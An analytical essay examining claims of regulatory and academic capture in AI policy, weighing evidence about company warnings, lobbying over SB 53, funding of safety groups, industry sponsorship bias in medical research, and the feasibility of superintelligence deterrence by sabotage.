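People who distrust the AI industry usually think that companies have captured AI policy, and they see the ties of Wang, Schmidt and Hendrycks as an example. Regulatory capture is the shaping of public rules to serve the industry they should govern. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and the dominant companies employ many of those people. Research can also be captured, when companies influence what researchers study or say by funding, employing or consulting them.

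Critics combine four accusations. They say that warnings about powerful AI help to sell it, that established companies want rules that burden their rivals, that researchers who ought to criticise AI companies stay quiet because the companies give them money or jobs, and that safety groups serve their wealthy backers. Each accusation needs different evidence, and a person can consistently believe one and reject the rest.

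### Warnings as advertising

Gizmodo made this accusation against the paper. Others made it against AI companies in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI declared their own models dangerous and asked for regulation. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) suggested that the companies wanted public favour, a say over their own safety rules, and money from upcoming stock-market listings. Legum's *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026) called the proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "relatively toothless". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers such as military AI, which already kills people.

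The accusation holds only if the warnings make buyers or investors more eager and company leaders issue them for that reason. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) gives good evidence against the second condition. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology.

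But a sincere warning can be good for business. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The share sale was hugely successful anyway. This doesn't prove that the warning helped, since a company going public has to list its risks.

"Superintelligence Strategy" fits the accusation only in its military advice. Shoker's complaint applies there in an unexpected way, because Hendrycks and colleagues recommended more military AI rather than ignoring it. Their central warning, however, would be an odd way to promote the industry, since they told its investors that a capable enough AI system would provoke attacks on its datacenters.

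### Rules that burden rivals

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made this accusation in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay describing AI as "more akin to something grown than something made". Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups, as 404 Media reported.

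Amodei answered with a long statement about "inaccurate claims", in which he took care to agree with Vice President JD Vance that AI policy should maximise helpful uses and minimise harmful ones. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys". *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) noted that Hoffman's firm had invested in the company. Sacks had his own venture firm, so the quarrel over Anthropic's motives was largely between people with financial stakes in technology. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". It also quoted the safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were worried but thought the company benefited from presenting safety as a problem.

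A company can believe in a rule and also profit from it, so sincerity doesn't rule out capture. Sacks needed to show that Anthropic's favoured rules would cost small competitors more than they cost Anthropic, and that legislators adopted them because Anthropic lobbied for them. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law. But the law's main demands fall on leading developers, including Anthropic, so it is hard to see how it harms start-ups. Sacks's better argument was that a patchwork of state laws would slow everyone down.

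Specialists mostly worry about influence in the other direction. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) and found them chiefly concerned that companies would get no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with skewed priorities. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and 13 named advocacy. The SB 53 debate offers a possible case. According to Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that supported the bill, OpenAI asked the governor to waive its requirements for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government. Such an exemption would have suited OpenAI, which was already working with federal testers. OpenAI described its comments as an effort to harmonise the law with other standards.

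The paper contains some advice of this kind, such as its limits on open-weight models and chip sales. But that advice can lead to capture only if officials act on it. By August 2026, company leaders were flooding Washington with rival plans for superintelligence, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The following month, Donald Trump dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX", so the people influencing him were not those warning about superintelligence.

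### Safety groups and their backers

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, directed the suspicion at OpenAI's critics. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk and had subpoenaed nonprofits that criticised it, at least seven according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was Encode, which had three full-time staff and had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. In October 2025, after SB 53 became law, Calvin described how a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a subpoena. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case to intimidate its critics.

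Kwon replied that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that a safety group's decision to side with Musk raised "legitimate questions". OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. The Decoder reported that OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary had already complained that such groups kept dodging the question of "who is really funding them".

Kwon also published the subpoena's requests, which thezvi went through one by one in *OpenAI #15*. Several concerned Musk or Meta, and others asked for all of Encode's funders and every document about SB 53. thezvi, who was openly hostile to OpenAI, thought it fair to ask about donations from Musk but indefensible to ask about the bill. Kwon said that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Tyler Johnston,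 whose group the Midas Project received a similar demand, said that if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", though he agreed that Musk was out to get the company (quoted at length in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*).

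A month later Sacks accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of manufacturing public distrust of AI. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, above all Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), a spokesperson for the foundation replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and also wanted AI's benefits.

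The funding is real, but Sacks and Kwon also needed to show that it changed what the groups said or that the donors stood to gain. A donor who funds people because he already agrees with them may only have amplified their views. Sacks could have said more about what the donors stood to gain, because Moskovitz and another donor, Jaan Tallinn, had invested in Anthropic, as Schmidt had. No public evidence supported Kwon's suspicion about Musk in the cases of Encode and the Midas Project, although by Kwon's account Encode's lawyers refused to answer some of the requests.

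OpenAI was looking for a link to Musk, and the Center for AI Safety had one, since its director, Dan Hendrycks, advised Musk's company xAI. The Center had also taken grants from Open Philanthropy. But no evidence connects Musk or Open Philanthropy to the paper's advice, and Hendrycks was warning about a military AI race well before he wrote it.

### Company money and what researchers say

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla are among the best-known proponents of the view that technology companies tame their academic critics. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), they compared the companies with the tobacco industry and searched the records of computer scientists at four leading universities. About half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. This shows how common the ties are, but not whether they change what researchers write. Ten of Wei's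 17 experts also named academic capture as a channel of influence, but interviews are evidence of what informed people believe happens, not of how often it does.

The accusation requires that a researcher with a conflict of interest says less, or something milder, than he would have said without it. The pressure to do so is sometimes visible. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander tells the story to show that people who warn about AI mean it. It also shows a company using equity to discourage criticism, and colleagues who signed would have left no public sign that they had.

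Hendrycks, who holds posts at xAI and Scale, is the paper's most likely case of this kind of capture. The Grok 4 dispute gives some support to that view, but his later call for a pause counts against it. In November 2026 he also publicly attacked Anthropic, a leading AI company. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement accusing the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about. *The MisAnthropic Statement* also accuses Anthropic of "safety branding" and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", so a safety group was making much the same complaint as Sacks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

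This shows that Hendrycks was unfriendly to Anthropic, but not that he was independent of the industry. Anthropic competes with xAI, and an xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, signed the statement. The statement's preamble acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic for trading on a reputation for safety. Disclosure was again a little imprecise. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety said it had "joined" a coalition in signing. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that the Center had led the coalition.

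### What sponsorship does to conclusions

Medicine has the best measurements of how financial ties affect research. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

| What the reviewers compared | Sponsored studies relative to others (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
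|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 times as often (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |

Sponsored studies also drew conclusions that matched their own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of the others.

Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard checks for bias, and the sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the bias came from something the checks don't measure. For instance, a company can test its drug against a weak alternative in an otherwise well-run trial.

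Even among trials with some industry involvement, more involvement goes with more favourable results. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%), compared with 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). Part of that gap may not be due to bias, because companies are more willing to fund a trial alone when they expect the drug to work.

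These findings apply only partly to a policy paper. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out that analysts can compare trials because most declare their funding and many follow similar designs. "Superintelligence Strategy" has no funding statement, and there is no large set of similar papers by authors without ties, so nobody can calculate a risk ratio for it. Readers of a policy argument can also see most of the reasoning, whereas readers of a drug trial never see the patients and have to trust whoever collected the data. But in both cases, a careful check of what is on the page can miss a bias in what the authors chose to examine.

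### When a motive matters

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much of the safety funding, told Roytburg that focusing on rich donors misses the point. He said the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". This is the standard reply to attacks on motive, and it is correct as far as arguments go, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who makes it or what they hope to earn.

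Much of what people say about AI policy is testimony, however, and motive matters in judging testimony. Suppose an independent tester would report a pass 90% of the time if a model had passed its safety tests and 10% of the time if it hadn't. Her report of a pass multiplies the odds of a pass by nine. If a company's loyal adviser would report a pass 95% of the time when the model had passed and 50% of the time when it hadn't, his report less than doubles the odds. He may be telling the truth, but a listener who can't see the tests should still learn less from his report than from hers. Hendrycks's assurance about Grok 4 and Wang's story about why he took on military work were both testimony.

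An author's motives can also affect which facts he selects and which options he leaves out. Readers can check the paper's figure for China's chip subsidies, but checking the facts in the paper won't show them what was left out. A reader who knows that Schmidt makes drones might ask whether the authors considered spending the money on something else. The question is worth asking, but it has to be answered through defence analysis rather than by looking at Schmidt's shareholdings.

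None of this applies to a deductive argument, such as the paper's argument that states have a reason to stop a rival's superintelligence because they lose whether or not the rival keeps control of it. Readers can dispute the premises or accept the conclusion, and knowing that Wang has a Pentagon contract doesn't help them do either.

### Could rivals detect and sabotage a project?

For deterrence by sabotage to work, a state with a reason to act must also recognise in time that a rival is getting close to superintelligence, and be able to disable the project at an acceptable risk of war. The rival has to know all this, or it won't hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues thought espionage and sabotage would be relatively easy.

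AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, disputes the first two steps. Chips, computing power and datacenters are the obvious things to watch, but progress may come from better algorithms, new model architectures or more efficient use of data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. A state that counts chips could therefore miss a breakthrough. It could also see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack.

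Speed makes both errors worse. If the last steps take days, a state that suspects its rival has no time to gather better evidence, and each side may strike because it expects the other to. Development is also spread over many companies and sites. Spying could itself be destabilising, because an agent who can monitor a rival's project can probably steal from it and speed up the work at home.

Hendrycks and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They wanted states to distinguish threatening projects from datacenters that only run consumer services, and they expected AI-assisted verification to help once development needed less centralisation or computing power. According to the commentary, though, the tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late. That objection seems right for a sudden breakthrough on modest hardware. It is weaker if superintelligence requires enormous datacenters, which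 are hard to hide, so the dispute depends largely on which scenario is more likely.

Readers can follow this exchange without knowing the authors' finances. Knowing Wang's would even mislead them, because the alleged mistake is that the paper overrates chips and neglects algorithms and data, and his company sold data.

The critics have ties of their own. Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, launched AI Frontiers, the site that published the objection, in 2025. The commentary also recommends a RAND analysis of the framework's other problems by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, and Hendrycks and colleagues thank Rehman in their acknowledgements. The commentary calls the framework "compelling" and says that readers owe its authors "a debt of gratitude". These ties would, if anything, make the critics gentler, so it is reasonable to discount their praise a little,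 but not their point about DeepSeek.
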